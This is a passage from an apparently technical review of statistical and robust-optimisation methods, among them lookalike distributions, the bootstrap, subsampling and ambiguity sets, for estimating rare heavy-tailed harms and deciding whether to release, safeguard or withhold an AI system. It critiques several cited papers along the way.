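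Nordhaus suggests including more and more extreme events to see whether the best policy keeps changing. A building code that considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year might keep houses 100 metres from a fault. The tail matters if including rarer earthquakes raises that distance to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, but it doesn't matter much if the distance hardly changes. In the deployment example with p = 0.01, raising the cap changes the choice from Safeguard to Withhold. Raising it further doesn't change the choice again, even though the expected loss keeps growing.

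The test should count only harm that the decision can affect. If a rival will release an identical system anyway, withholding the system prevents much less of the worst harm than calculated. Whether people can correct a mistake also matters. Weitzman thinks waiting to learn more about climate change is risky because about 35% of added carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century. A company can shut down a model on its own servers within hours, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

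### Borrowing a distribution from something similar

When there are too few losses to estimate a tail at all, an analyst can borrow a distribution from a comparable process. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls this a lookalike distribution. In one version, the analyst takes the distribution F of an older process, such as conventional warehouse automation, and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure with distribution F_Z:

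F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F(t) + ε × F_Z(t)

Perrier applies this to a hypothetical logistics business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Picking without AI takes 10 units of time on average. A robot takes 8, but has a 2% chance of a failure whose length follows a power law. The paper compares the business without AI, with AI only in the warehouse, and with AI at all three stages.

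Two simulations combine the stages. One uses a copula, a formula for how several quantities vary together. The other uses a Markov chain, in which the system moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure with set probabilities. In the table, value at risk is the total cost or time that only 5% of runs exceed, and expected shortfall is the average of the worst 5% of runs.

| Simulation | Use of AI | Mean | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
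|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula | Warehouse only | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Copula | All stages | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain | Warehouse only | 40.36 | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Markov chain | All stages | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

In the copula simulation, using AI throughout lowers the value at risk by 29% but raises the expected shortfall by 25%. A manager who looked only at the value at risk would miss the danger. Nearly all the other results differ between the two simulations. Using AI only in the warehouse improves all three measures in one and worsens all three in the other. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the mean, but this is true only in the copula simulation.

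The weak point is that somebody has to choose ε and F_Z. For forecasting, Perrier gives the AI a 2% chance of an error that is meant to be unusually large. But these errors average 3.74, while ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10 and a typical size of about 8, so the "large" errors are mostly smaller than the ordinary ones. For picking, Perrier never states the exponent of the power law, although it can matter more than anything else in the model. Suppose that ordinary failures cause 10 units of harm on average, and that 2% of failures are extreme and cause at least 100. The average harm per failure is then 12.8 if the exponent is 3, 31.8 if it is 1.1, and infinite if it is 1 or less.

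Perrier suggests that experts choose these numbers and revise them as data arrive. The data will mostly improve estimates of the ordinary part of the distribution. A 2% chance of extreme failure changes the cumulative distribution by at most 0.02, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the checks Perrier recommends, needs about 4,600 observations before a gap that small is significant. Estimating the exponent is harder still, because collecting just 20 extreme failures at a 2% rate would take about 1,000 observations.

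An appendix proposes asking a language model for made-up results and treating them as data. The sample prompt describes the forecasting system as "accurate most of the time but occasionally produces large outliers", so any heavy tail in the answers could come from the prompt. Collecting more answers would make the estimate look more precise without adding any evidence about the real system.

A better use of the formula is to find the values of ε at which the best choice changes. Suppose p is 0.001 in the deployment example, and a share ε of harmful events costs $100 billion instead of $1 billion. Release is the best choice if ε is below 2.4%, and Safeguard is best from there up to about 70%. Experts who can't estimate ε precisely may still be able to judge whether it is above or below 2.4%. But they also have to justify the $100 billion figure, because if the extreme events cost $1 trillion,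 the threshold for switching to Safeguard falls to 0.23%.

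## Resampling the record

Resampling starts from the record alone, whereas borrowing a distribution adds assumptions to a sparse record. The analyst draws many simulated records from the real one and sees how much the answer varies among them. The best-known version is the bootstrap.

### The bootstrap, step by step

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced the technique for a common problem. Someone has calculated an average or a median from a record, and wants to know how different it might have been if chance had produced another record. With n observations, the steps are:

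1. Give every observation in the record the same probability, 1/n.
2. Draw n observations at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some will turn up several times and others not at all. The result is one resample.
3. Recalculate the estimate from the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.

The range of the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval. The reasoning is that a resample differs from the record in roughly the way the record differs from the truth. The analyst doesn't need a formula for the spread or an assumption about the distribution's shape, but must assume that the observations are independent and come from the same source.

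The bootstrap works well even with little data when conditions are favourable. Efron drew samples of 13 values from a normal distribution and used the bootstrap to estimate the typical error of the median. The estimates averaged 1.01 over 200 trials, and the true value was 0.95.

### Recomputing the decision

Suppose the company's 30 system-years had included one harmful event instead of none. The estimate of p would then be 1/30, and Safeguard would be the best choice, with an expected payoff of 3.7 against −23.3 for Release. To see how robust that choice is, the company can resample the 30 system-years and find the best option in each resample.

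| Events in the resample | Share of resamples | Estimate of p | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | Release |
| 1 | 37% | 0.033 | Safeguard |
| 2 | 19% | 0.067 | Safeguard |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.1 or more | Withhold |

Release wins in 36% of the resamples, Safeguard in 56% and Withhold in 8%. These shares are not the probabilities that each option is best, because Release wins only in the resamples that leave out the harmful event, and the company knows that the event happened. A resample leaves out any given observation about 37% of the time, whether the record covers 30 years or 3,000, so the 36% is hardly evidence that p is low.

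A Bayesian with a uniform prior and the same record would give a 0.5% chance that p is below 1/300, where Release is best, a 64% chance that Safeguard is best, and a 35% chance that Withhold is. These figures depend on the prior, but they do account for the fact that a system which has caused harm can't have a p of zero. The resamples are still useful as a warning that the decision depends on a single observation.

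With no event in the record, even the warning disappears. Every resample is empty, every estimate of p is 0, and Release wins 100% of the time. Efron's simplest example already implies this. If a record consists of zeros and ones and has an average of x̄, the variance of the resampled averages is

x̄ × (1 − x̄) / n

which is 0 when x̄ is 0. The company would get a confidence interval running from 0 to 0, although the same 30 clean years are compatible with a p of 0.095 by the exact version of the rule of three. Resampling can't produce an event that the record doesn't contain.

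Empty records are common when harm is rare. If p is 0.01, 74% of 30-year records contain no event, so an interval that is supposed to include the true value 95% of the time misses it at least 74% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a milder form of the problem in tests of language models. They simulated tests of between 3 and 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Bootstrap intervals and intervals based on the normal distribution both contained the true rate less often than they should have. The normal intervals also shrink to a single point when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. They recommend a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, or Wilson's 1927 interval, which behaves sensibly near 0 and 1. For 30 years without a harmful event, Wilson's interval runs from 0 to 0.11.

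### When one loss decides the average

The bootstrap can also fail when the record contains plenty of events. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that it can give the wrong spread for an average when the losses have infinite variance, which for a power law means a tail exponent of 2 or less. The distribution of the resampled averages does not converge to the correct one, however long the record, because it continues to depend on which losses happened to occur.

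*Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction* (2015) attributes the failure to how resampling repeats rare events. Suppose a record has 100 losses, of which 99 average $3 million and one is $300 million. A resample averages about $3 million if the largest loss is missing (37% of the time), $6 million if it appears once (37%), $9 million if it appears twice (18%) and at least $12 million otherwise. If the largest loss were $600 million, those averages would be about $3 million, $9 million, $15 million and at least $21 million. A longer record doesn't help, because its largest loss tends to be bigger too. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) shows that the bootstrap isn't reliable for an average unless the variance is finite.

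Records that happen to miss the tail are more dangerous because nothing about them looks odd. In the previous section's example with a tail exponent of 1.1, records of 100 events that included none of the largest 1% of events averaged about $3.8 million, far below the true average of $11 million. Resampling such a record would typically give a 95% interval from about $2.6 million to $5 million. The company might conclude from this narrow range that it knew the average fairly well.

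The method fails for the largest loss. The largest loss in a resample is never larger than the largest in the record, and equals it about 63% of the time. But a second real record of the same length would have an even chance of containing a larger loss than any in the first.

The bootstrap can be unreliable for rare outcomes even when the variance is finite. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, used it to estimate the chance, about 1 in 100,000, that a sum of random quantities would exceed a high level. When the quantities had a thin tail, the 95% intervals contained the true chance more than 90% of the time, even with only 100 observations, though the intervals were extremely wide. When the tail exponent was 4, which leaves the variance finite, the intervals missed far too often with fewer than 10 million observations. Heavy tails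 require more data because a very large sum usually results from one enormous term, which may be bigger than anything in the record. With thin tails, a very large sum results from many slightly high terms, which ordinary data describe well.

### Smaller resamples and fitted tails

One remedy is subsampling, in which the analyst draws b of the n observations in the record without putting any back. b must be large but much smaller than n. The largest recorded loss is then missing from most subsamples, just as the largest possible losses are missing from most records.

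Romano and Wolf (1999), in *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case*, apply this to averages. For each subsample, they calculate the difference between its average and the average of the whole record, then divide by the subsample's own standard error so that they don't need to know the tail exponent. They use the spread of the results to set the width of the interval around the record's average. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average when they tested the method on records of 100 losses from a power law.

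| Tail exponent | Intervals from the normal distribution | Intervals from subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 88% |
| 1.1 | 24% | 61% |

Subsampling is clearly better, but an interval that contains the true value 61% of the time is a poor basis for a decision. The analyst also has to choose the subsample size b. Romano and Wolf suggest trying many values and looking for a range in which the interval hardly changes, but they don't claim that this is optimal. The intervals are often much wider, as *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* points out. The method also needs a finite average, so it fails when the tail exponent is 1 or less.

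Another remedy is to fit a tail to the record and draw the largest losses from the fitted curve, so that resamples can contain losses bigger than any observed. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) develops a version for averages. Huang and colleagues tried the method for rare outcomes, fitting a generalised Pareto tail to every resample. Their intervals generally improved, but the results depended on how much of the data they treated as the tail. When they fitted the curve to the largest 5% of observations, 27% of the intervals contained the true value with 100,000 observations, and none did with a million. The fitted curve was slightly wrong, and more data only narrowed the interval around the wrong answer. Fitting only the largest 0.5% raised the share to 97% with a million observations. A company with 40 harmful events can't do the same,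 because 0.5% of 40 is less than one event.

Subsamples can also be used to choose a decision by vote. Qian, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Subsampled Ensemble Can Improve Generalization Tail Exponentially*, find the best option in each of many subsamples and adopt the one chosen most often. In their simplest example, someone decides how much to buy, from 0 to 1 units, of something that has no benefit and costs 1 per unit on average, so the right amount is 0. But the cost has heavy tails in both directions, and one hugely negative value can make the recorded average negative, which would favour buying the full unit. Under voting, an extreme value affects only the few subsamples that contain it. The chance of a bad decision then falls exponentially as the record grows, instead of as a power of its length.

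Voting works only if records as short as the subsamples lead to good choices more often than bad ones. That condition fails in the deployment example. If p is 1/30, a ten-year record has a 71% chance of containing no event, which would favour Release even though Safeguard is best. In their experiments with short records, Qian and colleagues used subsamples of ten observations. If the company drew subsamples of ten years from its 30-year record, which contains one event, Release would get 67% of the votes, Withhold 33% and Safeguard none. With subsamples of 20 years, Safeguard would win with 67%. Voting helps when extreme observations are misleading because it reduces their influence, but this is dangerous when those observations are the only evidence of a risk.

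### Events that come in clusters

The ordinary bootstrap draws observations one at a time, so it breaks up groups of related events. Suppose a developer has 300 system-years of experience from 30 copies of each of ten model versions, and all six harmful events came from one faulty version. The estimate of p is 0.02. If the developer resamples single system-years, Safeguard is the better option in about 98% of resamples, which makes the choice look settled.

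The alternative is to resample whole versions, drawing ten with replacement and keeping each version's 30 copies together. Release wins in the 35% of resamples that omit the faulty version, Safeguard wins in 64%, and Withhold wins in about 1%. The standard error of p rises from 0.008 to 0.019 because the developer really has ten observations, not 300.

For records in time order, the usual approach is to resample blocks of consecutive days or months, which keeps bursts of events intact. Romano and Wolf mention one such scheme, Künsch's moving blocks from 1989. Efron and Tibshirani extend the bootstrap to time series in their review, *Bootstrap Methods for Standard Errors, Confidence Intervals, and Other Measures*. The analyst has to choose blocks long enough to contain a whole burst, but longer blocks leave fewer to draw from.

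Block resampling can't help when the process that produces the events changes. Resampling Japan's breach reports from the spring of 2026 would have shown no sign of the surge that October, whatever the block length. Resampling versions can't reveal a fault that all ten versions share but that hasn't yet caused harm. The developer also has to know which events belong together before resampling them, and an incident database may not record this.

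When there are few clusters, intervals can be too narrow even after the standard correction for clustering. Bowyer and colleagues found this when they simulated tests with little data, in which several questions concerned the same passage of text. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

### The optimiser's curse

Another problem is that the estimate for the option that looks best tends to be too high, even if each option's estimate is right on average. An option can look best because it is good or because the record happens to overstate its value. This is the optimiser's curse, a term that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. The 2023 paper derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the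 highest of the average estimates.

The resamples from the one-event record show how large the effect can be. Suppose p is 1/30, so that the resamples represent other records the company might have had. For each record, the company picks the option with the highest estimated payoff. These estimates average $5.1 million, but the true payoffs of the chosen options average −$6.4 million. Always choosing Safeguard would yield $3.7 million on average. Nearly all the shortfall comes from the 36% of records with no event, where the company expects to gain $10 million from Release but would lose $23.3 million on average.

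A cautious decision-maker can compare the options by a pessimistic estimate instead of the average one. Liu, Gao and Hu (2026), in *Minimizing Upper Confidence Bounds*, calculate each option's average cost in every resample, then take the mean of the highest of these, such as the top 10%. This mean is an upper confidence bound on the option's expected cost, and they choose the option with the lowest bound. A decision-maker can use resampling in a similar way to choose the size of an ambiguity set.

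In the deployment example with one event, p averages 0.099 in the worst 10% of resamples. At that value the expected payoff is −89 for Release, −2.9 for Safeguard and 0 for Withhold, so the company withholds. It withholds at any confidence level above about 67% and uses the safeguard at any lower level. If the record contains no events, neither does any resample, so the company releases at every confidence level.

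Liu and colleagues tested the method on a factory that must decide what to produce without knowing what labour will cost, and that occasionally goes through very bad periods. With a well-chosen confidence level, the method's decisions from 120 observations had lower average costs than decisions based on the plain average of 240. The advantage shrank as the data grew. But they found the best level only by checking how the decisions turned out, and they acknowledge that choosing it in advance isn't easy. Their guarantee that the bound holds as often as promised requires losses with a finite third moment. For a power law, that means a tail exponent above 3, so the guarantee doesn't cover many of the losses that a cautious company would worry about most.

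### From small cyber events to catastrophes

Cyber insurers, like AI developers, have seen few catastrophes and fear much larger ones. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, try to learn about large events from smaller ones. They started with insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and had a language model decide which claims came from an event that hit several organisations. They found over 150 such events, linked to more than 5,000 claims. They checked 300 of these claims by hand and found that four had been linked wrongly.

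They measured the size of an event by the number of organisations that claimed, adjusted for the number of claims they had from each year, because insurance payments don't reveal the full economic loss. The measure seems reasonable for ranking events, since the four known catastrophes of the period, which each cost roughly $1 billion or more, all ranked in the top ten, with three of them as the top three.

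The sizes were consistent with a power law whose density falls as x^(−1.74). The chance of an event larger than x then falls as x^(−0.74), since adding up the density above x reduces the exponent by one. An event ten times as large is therefore about 5.5 times as rare. (The paper's equation 5 misprints the power as −1.74, which would make it 55 times as rare. The result that the paper gives, 0.183, comes from a power of −0.74.)

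Henderson and colleagues then resampled the events 10,000 times, fitted a new power law each time, and calculated how often events much larger than any in the data should occur. They compared the size of these events with the breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit, the largest event in the data by number of victims.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Average return period in years | Standard deviation in years | Standard deviation divided by average |
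|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 27.8 | 40.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 205.9 | 621 | 3.0 |
| 250 times | 474.1 | 1,904 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 times | 906.1 | 4,486 | 5.0 |

If MOVEit cost $2 billion, a loss of $200 billion should occur about once every 206 years. Henderson and colleagues call this an upper bound and find it encouraging, since natural disasters have caused two losses of that size in the last 20 years.

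This is a better use of resampling than applying it to the catastrophes alone, because 150 events contain far more information about the shape of the curve than four do. Refitting the tail each time also allows forecasts beyond the largest observed event. But the results are less reassuring than they look. The standard deviation is three times the average, which means that a few resamples with extremely long return periods pull the average up. Calculating an expected loss requires the average yearly probability, which is always higher than one divided by the average return period unless all the resamples agree. For example, if 95% of the resamples gave 64 years and 5% gave 2,900, the average and standard deviation would be almost the same as in the table, but the average yearly probability would be 1 in 67, three times as high as 1 in 206.

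The last row of the table also seems to contain an error. In an average of power laws with different exponents, those with the longest return periods carry more weight as event size increases, so the average should grow at least as fast as before. Based on the step from 100 to 250, an event 1,000 times the size of MOVEit should have an average return period of at least 1,670 years. The table's figure of 906 years is about right for an event 500 times the size of MOVEit.

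A comparison with history raises a larger doubt about the method. It predicts one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1 billion, the list of past catastrophes has nine in the 28 years from 1998. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses fell between 1998 and 2004, and that only one event since 2005 was ten times as costly as the most expensive catastrophe of 2020 to 2024. That may explain the gap, but it also means the frequency has changed a great deal, and resampling five recent years can't capture that change.

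On average, a lognormal distribution and a power law with a cut-off both fitted the resamples slightly better than the pure power law, though not significantly so. Both also predict fewer extreme events than it does. The paper keeps the pure power law because its focus is the worst case.

If losses are proportional to the number of victims, the tail exponent for losses is also 0.74, and the expected loss without a cap is infinite. Raising the cap tenfold multiplies the capped expected loss by about 1.8, according to the capped-mean formula in the previous section. The fitted curve has no upper limit, although the number of victims can't exceed the number of insured organisations.

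Losses may also grow more slowly than the number of victims. If doubling the victims raises the loss by less than about 67%, the tail exponent for losses is above 1 and the average loss is finite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger, but they don't estimate the relationship for their own events. To copy their method, an AI developer would need a log of small failures that each harmed several customers, including the number of customers harmed and the cost of each failure.

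## Robust optimisation over a set of distributions

Resampling produces records much like the one a company already has, so it can't show what happens if that record badly understates the risk. Distributionally robust optimisation starts from the same estimate but applies the maxmin rule to a set of distributions around it, judging each option by its worst expected result across the set. Operations researchers have worked out how to construct the set, how large to make it and how to solve the resulting problem.

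### From one distribution to many

Let x be a decision, Z the uncertain outcome and ℓ(x, Z) the resulting loss. In stochastic optimisation, the analyst assumes a single known distribution for Z and picks the x with the lowest expected loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann trace this method to two papers from 1955 in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), and note that the decisions it produces can be sensitive to errors in the distribution. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, uses no probabilities. The analyst decides which values of Z are possible and picks the x whose largest loss over those values is smallest.

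In the deployment example, robust optimisation leads the company to withhold, because a harmful event is possible under both of the other options. It also ranks Safeguard below Release, because if the event happens, the company ends the year at −993 with the safeguard and −990 without it. The safeguard makes the event ten times rarer, but this does not affect the ranking because the rule ignores probabilities.

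Distributionally robust optimisation keeps the probabilities but allows for several versions of them:

min over x of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] ]

Here 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, the collection of distributions that the decision-maker treats as possible. The part in brackets is the worst-case expected loss of x. The problem reduces to stochastic optimisation if 𝒫 contains a single distribution, and to robust optimisation if 𝒫 contains every distribution over the possible outcomes.

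### What goes into the set

The first ambiguity sets fixed a few averages and left everything else open. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Such sets are easy to specify, but they contain very different distributions. If an operator knows only that losses can't be negative and average $2 million, the chance of a loss of $100 million or more could be as high as 2%, because a distribution with 98% of its probability at zero and 2% at $100 million has the right mean. If the operator also knows that the standard deviation is $1 million, Chebyshev's inequality lowers the limit to about 1 in 9,600. The exponential losses tabulated earlier have the same mean and standard deviation, but their chance of reaching $100 million was 1 in 10⁴³. More data wouldn't narrow this range, since the operator already knows both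 figures exactly.

Newer sets contain every distribution within some radius r of a reference distribution P̂, which is usually the observed data or a model fitted to them. This requires a measure of distance. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P, P̂) = Σ P(z) × ln(P(z)/P̂(z))

where the sum runs over all outcomes z. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as P puts more probability on outcomes that are rare under P̂. It also has a practical meaning. If P were true, each new observation would add KL(P, P̂), on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of P. With a divergence of 0.01, it would take about 300 observations for the odds to reach 20 to 1.

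KL sets have the same weakness as the bootstrap. If P̂ gives an outcome zero probability, any P that gives it positive probability is infinitely far from P̂. A company that estimated P̂ from its 30 years without a harmful event would get p = 0, and a KL set of any finite radius around that estimate would contain only p = 0.

Swapping P and P̂ in the formula fixes this. Kuhn and colleagues call the result a likelihood ambiguity set, because it contains the distributions under which the observed record would have been reasonably likely. For n years without a harmful event, the swapped divergence is −ln(1 − p). With a radius of (ln 20)/n, the set contains every p for which (1 − p)^n is at least 0.05, which is the exact version of the rule of three. When n is 30, p can be as high as 0.095.

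The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of sand, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Here outcomes are losses, so the distance is in dollars. Moving a probability of 0.009 from no loss to a loss of $1 billion gives a distance of 0.009 × $1 billion, or $9 million. Moving a probability of 0.00009 from no loss to a loss of $100 billion gives the same distance. A Wasserstein set can therefore include losses that have never occurred, as long as they aren't both too large and too probable.

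### The company's choice

Suppose the company's best estimate of p is 0.002, which favours Release over Safeguard by 8 to 6.8. The company doubts the estimate, so it considers every p within a KL radius of 0.01. Since each year either has a harmful event or doesn't, the condition is

p × ln(p/0.002) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.998) ≤ 0.01

The largest p that satisfies it is about 0.011. At that value, the expected payoff falls to −1.1 for Release but only to 5.9 for Safeguard, so the company chooses Safeguard.

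A Wasserstein set leads to the same choice with simpler arithmetic. Each extra dollar of expected harm costs the company a dollar without the safeguard and ten cents with the safeguard. For a radius of δ million dollars, the worst-case payoffs are 8 − δ for Release and 6.8 − δ/10 for Safeguard. A radius of 9 gives −1 and 5.9. In general, the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein set is at most the ordinary expected loss plus the radius times the steepness of the loss. Machine-learning engineers add a similar penalty, called a regulariser, to stop models from fitting their training data too closely.

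The choice hardly depends on the exact radius. Safeguard beats Release once the KL radius exceeds 0.0004, and it beats Withhold until the radius reaches 0.18. A company unsure whether the right radius was 0.001 or 0.1 would therefore choose Safeguard either way.

### Duality

With two outcomes, anyone can find the worst distribution by trial and error. Most real problems have far more outcomes, and the inner maximum then runs over infinitely many distributions. Duality, a standard technique in optimisation, turns that search into a much smaller one. For a KL set, the result is

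max over P of E_P[ℓ] = min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ × ln E_P̂[e^(ℓ/λ)] }

The left side involves every distribution in the set, while the right side involves only the reference distribution P̂ and one number, λ. Suppose an adversary may choose any P to maximise the expected loss, minus a penalty of λ for each unit of divergence from P̂. The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each outcome under P̂ by e^(ℓ/λ), which makes bad outcomes more likely, and then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Any λ gives an upper limit on the worst-case expected loss, and the lowest of these limits equals the worst-case expected loss.

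For Release, the loss is 1,000 with probability 0.002 and the radius is 0.01. The right side is lowest when λ is about 580, where the two terms are 5.8 and 5.3. The worst-case expected loss is therefore 11.1, and subtracting it from the revenue of 10 gives −1.1, as before. An analyst who stopped at λ = 1,000 would get a loss of 13.4, which is too high, but no choice of λ would give a loss below the worst case.

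For a Wasserstein set, the adversary's best reply moves each observation in the data separately, to wherever the extra loss exceeds the transport cost by the most. In both cases the analyst can then choose x and λ together, often with standard software. Another approach is to solve the problem for a few scenarios, search for the scenario that the solution handles worst, add it to the list and repeat. In theory this can take a very large number of rounds, but Kuhn and colleagues report that a few are often enough in practice.

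### The average of the worst outcomes

Banks and insurers often measure risk by conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst β share of outcomes. It is also called expected shortfall, the term used in the logistics simulations. Although it is calculated from a single distribution, it equals the worst-case expected loss over a particular ambiguity set.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely losses and β is 5%. An adversary may reweight the losses, but may not multiply any loss's probability by more than 1/β, which is 20. Each loss starts with probability 1/100, so none can end up with more than 1/5. The adversary does the most damage by putting probability 1/5 on each of the five largest losses. The expected loss is then the average of those five, which is the conditional value-at-risk.

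The same holds for the family of coherent risk measures. A measure is coherent if adding a fixed sum to every loss adds that sum to the risk, doubling every loss doubles the risk, larger losses never mean less risk, and a mixture of two positions is never riskier than the corresponding average of their risks. Kuhn and colleagues cite the theorem that every coherent measure that meets a mild continuity condition is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. An observer therefore can't tell from a company's choices whether it trusts its distribution and dislikes large losses, or doubts its distribution and is indifferent to risk.

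In the deployment example, judging by the worst β share of years multiplies p by 1/β.

| How the company judges its options | Value of p used | Release | Safeguard | Withhold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate taken at face value | 0.002 | 8 | 6.8 | 0 | Release |
| KL set with radius 0.01 | 0.011 | −1.1 | 5.9 | 0 | Safeguard |
| Average of the worst 5% of years | 0.04 | −30 | 3 | 0 | Safeguard |
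| Average of the worst 1% of years | 0.2 | −190 | −13 | 0 | Withhold |

Using the KL set with a radius of 0.01 is equivalent to judging the options by the worst 18% of years. By this measure, it is mildly cautious.

### Choosing the radius

One method is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The true expected loss will then exceed the worst-case expected loss in at most 5% of cases. The likelihood set for the clean record worked this way, and its radius shrank in proportion to 1/n. According to Kuhn and colleagues, a likelihood set whose radius shrinks at that rate gives the least conservative bound for a fixed level of confidence in long records. But the guarantee assumes that the observations are independent and come from the process that will operate after release, and a developer who has just replaced the model can't assume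 that the earlier observations come from that process.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, object that the usual confidence levels are unrelated to the decision being made. In their test on a portfolio of ten assets, confidence levels from 90% to 99% led to very conservative investments. They prefer to try many levels of robustness and use resampling to estimate how each would perform on new data.

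They found that choosing the level of robustness with the best average result can mean choosing no robustness at all. They had only 50 months of data for the portfolio, so the estimated distribution was bound to be poor, yet the average result was best when the investor trusted it completely. A moderate level of robustness did, however, reduce the variance by 42% while lowering the average result by only 0.07%. In a second test, which used a model to classify 569 cases from a breast cancer dataset, some robustness reduced the variance by a third and also improved the average result by 1.1%.

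Gotoh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when rewards are concave and the decision can change by small amounts. For a KL penalty, the worst-case expected reward is approximately

mean − (δ/2) × variance

where δ is the amount of robustness. At the decision with the highest mean, the mean is flat, so a small move away costs almost nothing, while the variance can fall steeply. They therefore advise plotting the mean against the variance for many values of δ and choosing from the curve. The company can't make small moves between its three options, so caution is more expensive for it. At p = 0.002, switching from Release to Safeguard reduces the variance by 90% but also reduces the expected payoff by 15%. Resampling also has its usual limitation: with no harmful event in the record, the estimated variance of Release is zero.

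The company then has to choose the radius by judgement, but it can do so in a form that people can argue about. It could start with the size of the change in p that it wants to withstand. For example, Japan's reports of data breaches rose about ninefold in half a year. Covering a ninefold rise in p, from 0.002 to 0.018, takes a KL radius of about 0.024, at which Safeguard still has a worst-case payoff of 5.2. Alternatively, the company could apply the satisficing rule with a divergence in place of a range, naming the payoff it needs and finding the largest radius at which each option still delivers it. If it only wants to avoid an expected loss, that radius is 0.008 for Release and 0.18 for Safeguard.

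### What the set implies about extreme losses

So far the size of the loss has been fixed. When it isn't, the choice of distance can matter more than the radius. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, proved that every KL set around a reference distribution, however small its radius, contains distributions whose tail probability falls no faster than

c / (ln P̂(X > x))²

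where c is a constant. If the reference has an exponential tail, this is a power law with exponent 2, so the variance is infinite. If the reference is itself a power law, the formula becomes c divided by the square of ln x, which hardly falls at all. Going from losses of a thousand times the smallest loss to losses of a million times makes them only four times rarer.

If losses follow a power law, the average of e^(ℓ/λ) in the duality formula is infinite for every λ, so the worst-case expected loss and the worst-case expected shortfall are both infinite. Blanchet and Murthy call such analyses "neither useful nor interesting".

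They recommend Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α that includes the KL divergence as the case α = 1. When α is above 1, the penalty for making a rare outcome much more likely is heavier. If the reference has a power-law tail with shape parameter γ (the reciprocal of the tail exponent), the worst-case tail has the shape parameter

γ* = γ / (1 − 1/α)

With α = 2, γ doubles and the tail exponent halves. As α approaches 1, the worst-case exponent approaches zero, which is the result for KL divergence.

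*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) shows that, for a Wasserstein set of radius δ, the worst-case chance of a loss above x is approximately δ × x^(−s) for large x. The analyst picks s when deciding how to measure the distance between two losses. If distance is the difference in dollars, s is 1. The tail exponent of the fitted distribution doesn't appear in the formula, provided it is larger than s.

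To compare the three sets, suppose the fitted distribution is a power law with exponent 2 and a smallest loss of $1 million. Under this distribution, the chance of a loss above $10 million is 1 in 100. Each set's radius is chosen so that the worst-case chance within the set is 1 in 37. For the KL set, that radius is again 0.01.

| Loss above | Fitted chance | Worst case, KL | Worst case, Rényi with α = 2 | Worst case, Wasserstein with s = 1 |
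|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 37 |
| $100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 550 | 1 in 1,100 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 640 | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 18,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 5.9 million | 1 in 24 million |

Sets that give similar worst-case figures for moderate losses can differ by a factor of more than 10,000 for the largest losses. The fitted average is $2 million per event. Under the Wasserstein set the worst-case average is only $2.04 million, because the radius lets the average rise by only about $41,000. Each entry in the table has its own worst-case distribution, and no single distribution in the set reaches all the entries. Under the KL set the worst-case average is infinite, and it is more than $500 million even with losses capped at $1 trillion. Under the Rényi set it is also infinite here, though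 only just. It would be finite for the European disaster losses described earlier, which had an estimated exponent of about 2.5.

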